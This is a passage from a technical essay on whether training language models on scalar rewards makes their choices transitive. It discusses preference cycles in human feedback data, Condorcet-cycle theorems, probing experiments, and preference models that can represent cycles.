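The policy's probabilities for a given prompt still rank the responses transitively, because each response has a single probability, though this ranking may differ from the reward's.

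Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes premise 2 on different grounds. He thinks people wrongly assume that reward specifies what the trained agent will want. In algorithms such as PPO, the traditional choice for RLHF, reward updates the model to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. He points out that evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it. If he is right, a network trained on a scalar reward need not contain a matching scalar.

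Turner mainly argues against the idea that agents will come to value reward itself, but the transitivity argument requires only that their choices line up with the scores. He also says he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, which is the case that matters here. So his essay takes away a reason to expect transitive choices, but it doesn't refute that conclusion.

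### Three questions are three prompts

Even if both premises hold perfectly, the model's own choices need not be transitive, because the reward $r(x,y)$ orders responses to a single prompt $x$, and asking the model about three pairs takes three prompts. This follows from the definitions rather than from experiments.

In the birthday example, the developer could also train the model on comparison questions such as "Which of these two answers is better, A or B?", where the model responds with the name of an answer. Two thirds of the annotators prefer answer A, so two thirds mark "A" as the better response. Bradley-Terry can fit any such rate exactly when a prompt has only two responses, and here it scores "A" above "B" by log 2, or about 0.69. The other two questions work the same way. The last row of the table gives the scores from the original comparisons, where annotators compared the three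 answers as replies to the user.

| Prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better, A or B? | 0.69 | 0 | – |
| Which is better, B or C? | – | 0.69 | 0 |
| Which is better, C or A? | 0 | – | 0.69 |
| The user's message about the birthday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No row contains a cycle, yet a policy that maximises this reward chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that is equally likely to choose either option, it makes each of those choices 99.9% of the time, although only two-thirds of people do. The three rates add up to almost 3, but for any mixture of consistent rankings the sum is at most 2.

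The proof that scores cannot represent a cycle assumes that A has the same score each time it appears. Here "A" scores 0.69 in the first row and 0 in the third, so the proof doesn't apply. The two scores also aren't comparable, because adding a constant to every score in a row changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The same is true of DPO, since its implicit reward also depends on the prompt.

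A much simpler reward can also make the model's choices cyclic. The prompt that Mazeika and colleagues use describes two states of the world as Option A and Option B, asks which the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with only the letter. A reward that scores "A" above "B" on every prompt ranks the two replies consistently, but it trains the model to pick whichever option comes first. If the blunt answer is listed before the practical one, the practical before the sympathetic, and the sympathetic before the blunt, the model's choices form a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues ask every question in both orders, which exposes this particular habit.

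Whether choices are transitive depends on what counts as the same option, and the choices themselves can't settle that. If "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" count as different outcomes, no set of choices is intransitive. A reward function takes the whole prompt as input, so by default it can give the two different rewards. For choices to be transitive across prompts, the model must value A in much the same way whatever the alternative is, and the training objective doesn't require this.

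The counterexample depends on the questions being separate. A model that has to rank all three answers in one response can't produce a cycle, and annotators who grade a whole conversation can give a lower score to a model that contradicts itself.

### The implicit reward is transitive by definition

A trained model's implicit reward can't show whether training made the model's choices transitive. Ranking responses by this reward never produces a cycle, but the reward only compares two policies' probabilities, so any two policies that give every response some probability define one. They could be two checkpoints from pretraining or two networks with random weights.

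A policy trained by Nash methods also has an implicit reward, even though no one fitted a score. For the birthday cycle, the policy that no other policy beats gives each answer a probability of one third. Suppose the reference policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are about −0.04, 0.01 and 0.05, so C ranks first, B second and A last. That order contradicts two of the three majorities and comes entirely from the reference policy's probabilities.

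*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) presents a method for preferences that may be non-transitive. The method also assigns each response a single number, which is its chance of beating a response drawn from a given policy. Although the preferences among the birthday answers are circular, these numbers rank them transitively, as C, A, B against a policy that always writes A and as A, B, C against one that always writes B.

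*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that a language model's single forced choice from a menu has an exact random utility representation: it is equivalent to giving each option a utility, adding random noise and taking the highest. This is because the model converts its internal scores for possible outputs into probabilities with the formula economists call multinomial logit. The result doesn't establish whether the utilities stay the same from one menu to the next, and the paper separately measures how well choices conform to the axioms of utility.

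AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts Rohin Shah's criticism of arguments from coherence, which starts from the observation that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, even the behaviour of a creature that just twitches. Since such a function exists for every possible policy, its existence can't be evidence of what training did to a particular one.

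### Reusing one evaluation

The best way to repair the installation argument is to add a hypothesis about how networks generalise. A model trained on one score per response has to get better at telling good responses from bad ones. When the model is then prompted to choose between two options, the easiest solution may be to reuse that ability by evaluating each option and naming the one it rates higher. If its evaluation of an option doesn't depend on the alternative, its choices will be transitive.

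A language model's internal state can hold such an evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that in reward models, a small linear layer is often enough to compute the score from the final hidden state.

In RLHF, however, that hidden state belongs to the reward model, a separate network from the policy. DPO does put the score in the policy, but as the difference between the policy's log probability and that of a reference policy, summed over every token of the response. The model has no access to the reference policy, and when given answer A in a prompt, it does not automatically compute how likely it would have been to write A. The model could reuse the score, but it would have to learn to do so.

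*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that models evaluate options one at a time. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which task in each pair to complete, and fitted a utility to every task. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict a task's utility from the activations for that task alone. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

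In Gemma, they also added the probe's direction to the activations over one task's text and subtracted it over the other's. Depending on the sign and strength, the model chose the first task from about 1% to 99% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

We would expect this in a finished model that reuses an evaluation, but it doesn't show whether a scalar reward produced that evaluation. The evaluation also changes with context. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored harmful tasks above benign ones, the reverse of its usual ranking. A smaller shift of the same kind could make preferences cyclic again. For example, comparing a blunt answer with a practical one might make clarity salient, while comparing the practical one with a sympathetic one might make feelings salient. The practical answer may then have a different value in each comparison.

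Linear probes have a further weakness as evidence, which Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, sets out. Write $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the model's internal states on two replies and $w$ for the probe's weights. A probe trained on the difference between the states computes

$$w\cdot(h_A-h_B) = w\cdot h_A - w\cdot h_B$$

which is one score per reply, subtracted. It would have this form even if the network stored preferences only as comparisons. Kirin therefore trained two small nonlinear networks on the internal states of a 2.6-billion-parameter model. The one that scored each reply separately picked the reply people preferred in 64.9% of pairs, and the one that read both replies together managed 65.6%. The gap is too small and uncertain to settle the matter. Gilg and colleagues face an extra difficulty, because they fitted scalar utilities to the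 choices first. Any cyclic part of the choices was gone before they trained the probe.

A more direct test is to compare a model's verdicts with its own implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained the model with three rounds of DPO on preferences it had labelled itself. After each round, they checked whether the response the model preferred as a judge also had the higher implicit reward. The verdicts and the implicit reward disagreed on between 48% and 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement improved only when they added a term to the training loss that rewarded agreement.

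This is weak evidence against the idea that reuse happens by itself. On pairs the model had already trained on, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the labels from the previous round. So the new judge was largely disagreeing with the old one, and may have been too erratic to agree with anything.

### What the reuse hypothesis predicts

If reuse is how scalar training makes choices transitive, utilities should be linearly readable from the model's internal states, and changing those utilities should change its choices. Preference training should also reduce cycles by more than a drop in random error can explain. If the scalar form of the reward is responsible, training the same starting model on the same data with a preference model that allows cycles should leave more cycles.

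The most specific prediction is the order of the model's preferences. In the earlier worked example, the majorities form a cycle, but the fitted scores give the order A, C, B. A model that reuses those scores should choose A over C and C over B, even though 60% of people prefer the opposite in each case. A model that had learned what most people pick in each pair would reproduce the cycle. A model whose consistency came from pretraining could keep whatever order it already had.

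Several results would refute the hypothesis:

- Cycles are as common after preference training as before it, once repeated questions have removed the noise.
- The model's choices bear no relation to the order of the scores.
- Stable cycles persist among responses whose scores are far apart, in both option orders and under different wordings.

Finding that a trained model's choices are transitive would not be enough to confirm that a scalar reward made them so. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices by seven recent models, but this result could have several other explanations.

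### Other sources of transitive choices

Pretraining could also make a model's choices transitive. Most individual writers are fairly consistent about what they like, and a model that imitates one of them will be too, even before preference training. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another more closely, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. The same data could also make each model's preferences consistent. But it could instead make them cyclic, since the birthday example shows that a mixture of people with consistent preferences can produce cyclic choices. The outcome depends largely on whether the model imitates the same sort of person from one question to the next.

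General capability also affects how often a model's choices form cycles. A model that misreads an option, or loses track of which letter belongs to it, will produce cycles by accident. Mazeika and colleagues report that cycles become rarer as models score higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A larger model might have the same preferences as a smaller one and just report them more reliably. Separating this from the effect of preference training requires comparing the same model before and after that training, rather than comparing different models.

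Training on long tasks could also make a model's choices more transitive. An agent that keeps exchanging flight bookings in a circle, paying a fee each time, ends up with its original booking and less money, so a scalar reward for the final result discourages such cycles. The reward has this effect only because all the choices fall within one episode and together lose money.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is sharpening, in which a model becomes more decisive without changing any of its preferences. Preference training with a small $\beta$ tends to cause sharpening anyway. Raheja and Pochhi call the extreme case, a policy that always gives the same response, preference collapse. The table shows how the cycle rate, with one choice per pair, changes when the odds of every choice are cubed. Cubing the odds is equivalent to sampling at a third of the original temperature, the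 setting that controls how random a model's output is.

| Chooser | Original odds | Odds cubed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores (60%, 70%, 78%) | 19% | 3% |
| Fair coin | 25% | 25% |
| Model that reproduces the birthday rates | 33% | 70% |

Sharpening removes most of the cycles that come from noise and makes real ones more frequent. An experimenter who only compared cycle counts before and after training could mistake the drop in noise cycles for a sign that training had made the model's preferences transitive. To rule that out, they can sample the original model at a lower temperature until it is as decisive as the trained one, or repeat each question many times and count only cycles among the majority choices.

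## Annotation data: how often human feedback contains cycles

The argument that training removes cycles applies only if the human feedback contains them. Cycles can come from individuals whose preferences are circular, or from pooling the preferences of people who are each consistent, as in the birthday example.

### Cycles within one person

The best-known evidence of circular preferences in individuals comes from an experiment that Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, ordered so that the chance of winning rose by 1/24 from each gamble to the next while the cash prize fell. He expected some people to overlook small differences in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. Someone who overlooks differences of up to 2/24 prefers the first gamble to the second and the second to the fourth, but the fourth to the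 first.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose first choices fitted this pattern. Each of the eight then judged all ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in, and played one chosen gamble for real money after each session. Tversky concluded that five violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in his statistical test and could confirm only one. Ranyard and colleagues used more accurate methods and put the number at three.

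Even those three need not have circular preferences, because a person whose ranking varies can also violate weak transitivity. *Transitivity of preferences* gives the example of an academic who always meets her student at whichever of three venues is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and over a term the rates of her choices match those of the birthday population, with days of the week in place of groups of annotators.

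They therefore test whether the three rates around a loop add up to between 1 and 2, as they must for any mixture of consistent rankings. People can fail this test even if they satisfy weak transitivity. Suppose another academic chooses the first venue over the second 90% of the time and the second over the third 90% of the time, but the first over the third only 70% of the time. He satisfies weak transitivity, but his rates around the loop (90%, 90% and 30%) add up to 2.1.

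The mixture model fits at least six of Tversky's eight participants. Regenwetter and his co-authors also examined 107 datasets in which many people had each made a few choices. The rates fell outside the limits in 12 of them, and significantly so in four, about as many as chance would produce. They put less weight on this result because some of the studies let people go back and change their answers.

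Later work has found more exceptions. Ranyard et al. reanalysed data from Tversky's study and four replications, using a model in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, which can produce cycles. For two of Tversky's eight participants, only a version of this model with circular preferences fitted the data. For four others, both a transitive and an intransitive model fitted. Ranyard et al. also report that earlier Bayesian analyses of the replications found strong evidence against the mixture model for about a quarter of participants. So a minority of people probably have circular preferences among gambles chosen to provoke cycles. Nobody chooses chatbot answers for that purpose, although the answers do differ on several dimensions at once.

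Under the mixture explanation, the academic's choices form a cycle even though she never had a circular preference. If those choices became training data, a reward model still couldn't assign scores that fit them all.

### Cycles from pooling

Kenneth May's *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954) gives an early example of a cycle in group data. May asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The students preferred the first partner to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29.

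Seventeen of the students had circular preferences individually, all in the same direction as the group, so pooling alone doesn't explain this cycle. Each partner beat the next on two of the three qualities, so a student who chose by counting qualities would have circular preferences. Without those 17 students, the second partner beats the first by 23 to 22 and the cycle disappears. Some of the 17 may have been wavering, since each student judged each pair only once, but random wavering would probably have produced some cycles in the other direction too.

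### Theorems about cycles in group preferences

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is tied, some set of scores matches every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The earlier three-line proof shows that a cycle rules out such scores. Conversely, if there is no cycle, some response must be unbeaten, because otherwise one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it and eventually revisit one, completing a cycle. Giving the unbeaten response the highest score, removing it, and repeating with the rest produces the required scores.

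The theorem only says that suitable scores exist. As the chess and colour examples showed, a Bradley-Terry fit can still miss them.

They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, A, C and D form one.

They also show that the responses always divide into tiers, each containing either a single response or a set that forms a cycle. Every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. Scores can therefore match every majority preference between tiers, and have to contradict some only within a tier. For example, a cycle among three mediocre answers doesn't prevent a reward model from scoring a clearly better answer above all of them.

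Liu, Long and colleagues then ask how likely a cycle is. They assume that each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$ and that every labeller ranks all the responses at random in the following way. The labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues to the end. This is the Luce model. With $n$ responses, at least three labellers, and weights that stay between two fixed positive limits, they prove that

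$$P(\text{at least one Condorcet cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on the number of labellers and the limits on the weights. As the number of responses grows, a cycle becomes almost certain.

The responses can be divided into separate groups of three. Under the Luce model, each group has some minimum chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others. With three labellers and equal weights, that chance is 1 in 18, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 43% with 30 responses, 85% with 100 and 99.7% with 300.

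### Where the cycles in the theorem come from

The paper concludes that human preferences very probably can't be captured by a reward model. But the randomness in the theorem lies in which rankings a small panel of labellers happens to have. All the labellers draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and in that distribution the share of people who prefer response $i$ to response $j$ is

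$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores $\log\lambda_i$, so a reward model can represent the population's preferences perfectly. The cycles appear because only a few people are asked.

If three responses have weights of 3.5, 2.33 and 1, labellers prefer the higher-weighted response in the three pairs 60%, 70% and 78% of the time. A panel of three labellers then has a majority cycle 2.9% of the time, and a panel of 101 has one less than 0.01% of the time. Adding labellers removes the cycles unless the weights are all equal, in which case the population has no majority preference on any pair.

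Three other assumptions limit what the theorem says about real feedback:

- Every labeller ranks every response, whereas many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt.
- The weights stay within fixed limits, so adding responses crowds more of them into the same range of quality and creates many near ties. If the range widened as responses were added, cycles could be much rarer.
- One cycle anywhere counts. With three labellers and equal weights, about 5.6% of triples are cyclic on average, whether there are ten responses or a thousand.

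The model also assumes that all labellers draw from one distribution, so it leaves out cycles that arise when groups want different things, as in the birthday example. Liu, Long et al. simulated random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of these produced a majority cycle. The simulation treated every division as equally likely, which may not be true of annotators' preferences.

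The same distinction applies to their second main result, that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, $n$, grows. With three labellers, the probability of one falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the population, however, the response with the highest weight always beats every other, unless another response has the same weight.

### What feedback datasets contain

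Studies of real annotators mostly measure whether people repeat their own judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used the PRISM dataset, in which people score chatbot responses, and the PluriHarms dataset, in which people score how harmful prompts are. They paired similar items scored by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

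Some of the differences are hard to explain as considered judgments. One PRISM annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. But the PluriHarms figure may overstate the problem. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those the researchers thought one prompt deserved a higher score. For the other three pairs, whose prompts had the same meaning, 16.7% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points.

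A person can rate answers inconsistently without producing a cycle. If someone scores three answers at 80, 60 and 40 and reverses the scores a week later, each set of scores still ranks the answers. A cycle requires separate comparisons of all three pairs. Unstable scores could lead to one, for example if A looks better than B on Monday, B better than C on Tuesday, and C better than A on Wednesday. But even random choices produce cycles in only a quarter of triples, so neither percentage is a cycle rate.

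Liu and colleagues at Skywork assembled 40 million preference pairs, from which they selected the training data for the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. They say that cycles typically appear among labels for similar prompts and responses, and name three common situations: near ties between answers that differ in style but not in substance, subjective questions with several defensible answers, and conflicts between groups of annotators. About three quarters of their pairs are objective and about three quarters have low controversy. They report that cycles and conflicting labels cluster in the rest, but don't say how many of either there are. People originally labelled at most about a million of the 40 million pairs, so their account mainly describes labels from AI models.

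The data-cleaning method also affects what a later comparison of models could show. It trains a "gold" reward model on labels that people have checked. For much of the remaining data, it keeps a pair only if the label agrees with both the gold model and a second judge, which is either another reward model or a group of language models. Since the gold model gives each response a score, the labels that agree with it for any one prompt cannot form a cycle. In a pipeline like this, a scalar reward model removes cycles from part of the data before the final reward model is trained on it.

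None of the three datasets shows how often human judgments form cycles. PRISM and PluriHarms contain ratings, and Skywork's team doesn't report a count. Ghafouri et al. note that in more widely used feedback datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice, which makes it hard to tell stable cycles from changes in a person's judgment. Researchers who need cyclic data sometimes build it from ratings, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* did by using different criteria for different pairs in a triple.

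### Noise or real disagreement?

On one view, cycles are mostly errors and developers should delete them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) develop a method for this in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*. They combine the verdicts of several AI judges into a network in which each arrow runs from the preferred answer to the other and is weighted by the strength of the preference. An algorithm then searches for the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle. They prove that if the answers have a true order and each judge gets each pair wrong less than half the time, enough judges will recover that order with high probability.

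In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a larger model generated ten candidate answers to each question, three small models judged them, and the system returned the one they ranked highest. Deleting cycles raised the average score over five benchmarks from 54.9 to 56.1. With a single judge instead of three, the gain was between 0.9 and 2.0 points.

These gains are weak evidence about human feedback. The cycles occur in AI judges' verdicts, and four of the five benchmarks consist of programming, mathematics or factual tasks whose answers can be checked. On such tasks, a cycle that includes both right and wrong answers must contain a mistaken verdict. The fifth benchmark, AlpacaEval, covers open-ended instructions. Its score rose from 31.0 to 32.4, but choosing a better single answer doesn't show that people agree on how to rank the answers.

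Deletion returns an order even when preferences really are cyclic. In the earlier example, 70% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The method would delete one of the two 60% preferences, but the data don't determine which. The resulting order would be either A, B, C or C, A, B, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit gave A, C, B.

Other evidence suggests that noise could account for many cycles in raw human labels, even if everyone shared the same ranking. When Skywork's annotators relabelled subjective pairs without AI tools, they agreed with the original human labels 76% of the time. Suppose that all the disagreement was error and that every pair was equally easy to get wrong. If the original labels were perfect, the new ones were wrong 24% of the time, and a triple with one new label per pair would form a cycle 18% of the time. If both sets of labels were equally unreliable,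 a triple would form a cycle 12% of the time.

A single mistake can also create many cycles. Regenwetter and his co-authors give the example of 102 items in a perfect order, except that the preference between one pair is reversed. If the two items are two places apart, this creates one three-item cycle, and if they are the first and last, it creates 100.

The opposing view is that some cycles contain information that a ranking would lose. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits preferences into a part that scores can represent and a part made of cycles, then looks for a small number of cycles that account for the second part. In the worked example, the log odds around the loop are about 0.85, 0.41 and 0.41. A least-squares version of the split assigns about 0.55 of each step to the cyclic part. This leaves about 0.29, −0.15 and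 −0.15, which fit scores in the order A, C, B. Scores therefore discard most of the preference in this example.

Singh and Davidov argue that modelling the cycles can improve predictions. Testing this on a particular dataset could settle the dispute for that dataset, since cycles that are only noise in the existing labels won't help predict new ones.

Cycles could also come from a shared bias. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who pay more attention to some comparisons than others and have default preferences, such as for concise answers. It shows that when attention is uneven, the log odds around a loop of comparisons generally don't add up to zero, so no scalar reward fits them exactly. Uneven attention alone need not reverse a majority preference, but it can when combined with a default preference.

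Suppose careful reading shifts annotators towards A over B by 1 on the log-odds scale, B over C by 1, and therefore A over C by 2. A habit of choosing the shorter answer shifts them the other way by 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5. With full attention, a majority still prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. If annotators give the last pair only half their attention, careful reading contributes 1 instead of 2, which is less than the habit's 1.5, so a majority prefers C to A. The feedback then contains a stable cycle even though all annotators have the same considered ranking and the same habit.

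Simply collecting more labels would separate random error from the other explanations, but not those explanations from one another:

| Source of the cycle | With more annotators | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error around a shared ranking | Fades | More labels for each pair |
| Groups who want different things | Remains | Analysing each group separately |
| A shared habit and uneven attention | Remains | Equally careful reading of every pair |
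| Circular preferences that many individuals share | Remains | None of these |

Telling them apart requires data in which people judge all three pairs drawn from the same three answers, some questions are repeated, and each judgment is linked to the person who made it. It also requires far more labels than preference datasets usually collect. With 100 labels on a pair, a 60% majority is only about two standard errors from an even split.

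## Modelling experiments: preference models that can represent cycles

A developer who thinks some cycles in the feedback are real can fit a preference model that can represent them. Several such models exist, and their developers have compared them with Bradley-Terry reward models on artificial cycles and standard benchmarks.

### Reading both responses at once

PairRM and PairPM use the simplest design, a network that reads both responses together. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes the usual recipe, which joins the prompt and both responses into one input and trains a classifier on the last token. Munos and his co-authors instead told a language model to output 1 or 2 to indicate which of two summaries was better. A network of this kind makes a separate prediction for each pair, so it can learn all three majorities in the birthday example.

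The drawback of a pairwise model is the computation it needs to rank many candidates. A reward model scores each response once, so ranking $K$ candidates takes $K$ passes through the network. A pairwise model needs one pass for every pair, or $K(K-1)/2$ in total. That is 10 passes for 5 candidates, 120 for 16 and 4,950 for 100, which is a lot of computation for a system that writes many answers and keeps the best.

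The prediction also depends on which response comes first in the input. Shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the log odds would remove it, but would take twice as much compute.

### Preferences as directions

The General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces, avoids both problems. It reads each response once, as a reward model does, but outputs a short vector instead of a single number. In the smallest version, response $i$ gets two coordinates, $(a_i, b_i)$, and the score of $i$ over $j$ is

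$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

The logistic function turns this score into the probability that people prefer $i$. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of presentation can't change the predicted preference. Larger versions use four, six or eight coordinates. They calculate this expression for each successive pair of coordinates and take a weighted sum of the results, using weights that the network computes from the prompt.

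Rock-paper-scissors fits into two coordinates. Place three responses at equal distances around a circle:

| Response | Direction | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The score of A over B is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5), or 0.87. The scores of B over C and C over A are also 0.87, so each response beats the next one 70% of the time. Multiplying the scores by a weight of 0.8 gives the two-thirds majorities of the birthday example.

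When all vectors have length one, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first response's vector to the second's. A response beats everything in the half circle ahead of it and loses to everything in the half circle behind. If all the responses lie within less than half a circle, the scores give an ordinary ranking. Cycles appear only when the responses are spread further round.

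Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every response has 1 as its second coordinate, so the score reduces to $a_i - a_j$. The paper proves that with enough coordinates the model can match any set of preference rates.

Two coordinates can match any preference rates among three responses if the vectors can differ in length. This includes the rates in the earlier chess example, which contain no cycle but don't fit Bradley-Terry. The General Preference Model could therefore outperform a reward model even on data with only transitive preferences.

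### Tests on constructed cycles

To test the model on cycles, its developers built cyclic data from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They compared different pairs of responses on different criteria. In one example from the paper, A has a higher honesty rating than B, B has a higher helpfulness rating than C, and C has a higher honesty rating than A. These labels form a cycle, although honesty alone ranks the three C, A, B.

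They made four datasets of this kind, with 216 to 363 instances each, and trained both types of model from Gemma-2B-it, a small open model from Google. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly on all four. The Bradley-Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

The paper compares the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but the best possible score for a ranking isn't much higher. A ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so it can score at most 67% if the test covers all three pairs equally. Three of the four results are close to that limit.

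The perfect scores confirm that the vectors can represent cycles in practice as well as in theory. They are weaker evidence of generalisation, because the test used different pairs from the same training dataset, and the models had gone through a few hundred instances 50 times. The developers selected triples that would form cycles, so the results don't measure how common cycles are in ordinary feedback.

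It isn't clear that anyone holds the preferences in these datasets. In the birthday example, people judge each pair as a whole and the majorities form a cycle. Here the researchers decided which criterion counted for each pair, and a person comparing the same answers might not have switched criteria.

The paper tries to answer this objection with two examples from UltraFeedback in which, it argues, cycles could arise under unchanged criteria. One is a request for the history of an arts centre in Mississippi:

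| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The paper suggests that evaluators might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C because C describes a different institution, and C to A because C is thorough. It reports no votes, and the ratings don't support a cycle. C is the best response by number of criteria won, since it beats B on three of the four and A on two, with one tie, while A and B split the criteria two to two. The other example, about a school cooking competition, doesn't produce a cycle either, since B beats A on three criteria and the proposed cycle requires A to beat B.

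### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes a model that keeps a scalar score and adds a cyclic part to it. Its starting point is a theorem from game theory, which states that any skew-symmetric preference score splits in exactly one way into a difference of scores and a remainder that averages zero for every response:

$$s(i \succ j) = r_i - r_j + c(i,j)$$

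To prove this, let $r_i$ be the average of $s(i \succ k)$ over all responses $k$, and let $c(i,j) = s(i \succ j) - (r_i - r_j)$. The average of $c(i,j)$ over $j$ is $r_i - r_i$ plus the average of all the $r_j$. That last average is zero because $s(j \succ i) = -s(i \succ j)$, so the scores cancel in pairs.

For the earlier example with majorities of 70%, 60% and 60%, this gives a cyclic part of 0.55 on each step, the same result as the least-squares version of Singh and Davidov's split.

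The "cyclic part" measures how far preferences depart from a difference of scores. The name can mislead, because preferences can depart in this way without any majority cycle. In the chess example, the majorities rank A above B above C, but the same calculation gives a cyclic part of 0.73 on each step, more than in the example with a real cycle.

Duplicates affect the split as they affect the Borda order. In the example with the real cycle, adding a second copy of C reduces the difference between A's and B's scores from 0.29 to about 0.02.

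The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model builds this split into the network. One output gives a scalar score, and another gives a General Preference Model vector for the cyclic part. A pair's preference score is the difference between the two scalars plus the skew-symmetric product of the two vectors. The amount of computation still grows in proportion to the number of responses.

### When a cycle leaves no room for a winner

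The main theoretical argument for the hybrid is that a General Preference Model with two coordinates can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose most people prefer a fourth birthday answer, D, to each of A, B and C. The vectors for A, B and C add up to zero, so D's scores against them also add up to zero and can't all be positive. Geometrically, D can beat only responses within a half circle, while the responses in a cycle have to spread around the whole circle.

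Four coordinates are enough for this example. A, B and C can keep their positions in the first two coordinates and share the values (1, 0) in the other two, which leaves the cycle unaffected. If D is (0, 0, 0, −1), it scores 1 against each of them.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* states a more general theorem that, for any fixed number of coordinates, there is a cycle for which the model cannot also represent a response D that beats every member. The published proof is weaker than this statement because it covers only one way of placing the cycle. It puts the members at the same angles in every pair of coordinates, then shows that no vector for D can beat them all. But the same cycle would fit into a single pair, leaving the other coordinates free for D.

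The theorem does hold if the model must reproduce exact preference rates. In one example, each of five responses beats two of the others and loses to the other two, always by the same margin. If the model matches those rates with four coordinates, the five vectors must add up to zero, so D's scores against them again add up to zero. For any fixed number of coordinates, a large enough version of this game uses all of them.

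The hybrid can instead give D a high scalar score. The vectors in its cyclic part have length one, which limits how much that part can add or subtract, so a large enough lead in scalar score always determines the preference. In practice the developers clip the scalar to a fixed range, so this only works if the range is wide enough for the scalar to outweigh the cyclic part.

They tested this with more data constructed from UltraFeedback. Each prompt had three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat the others on all the selected criteria. That makes six pairs, three of which involve the dominant response. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant response, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage faster than a General Preference Model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. The version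 with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle, as the geometry predicts.

Four coordinates can represent this pattern, so the hybrid's advantage over the four-coordinate version must be that it learns the pattern more easily. Apart from the rules about vector length, a hybrid with a two-coordinate cyclic part is a special case of the four-coordinate model. Its scalar takes up one pair of coordinates, as $(r_i, 1)$, and its cyclic part takes up the other.

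### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Most evidence about ordinary preferences comes from RewardBench and its successor. *RewardBench* (2024) gives a model a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response and counts how often the model prefers the chosen one. A PairPM model built on Llama 3 8B scored 85.7 on it.

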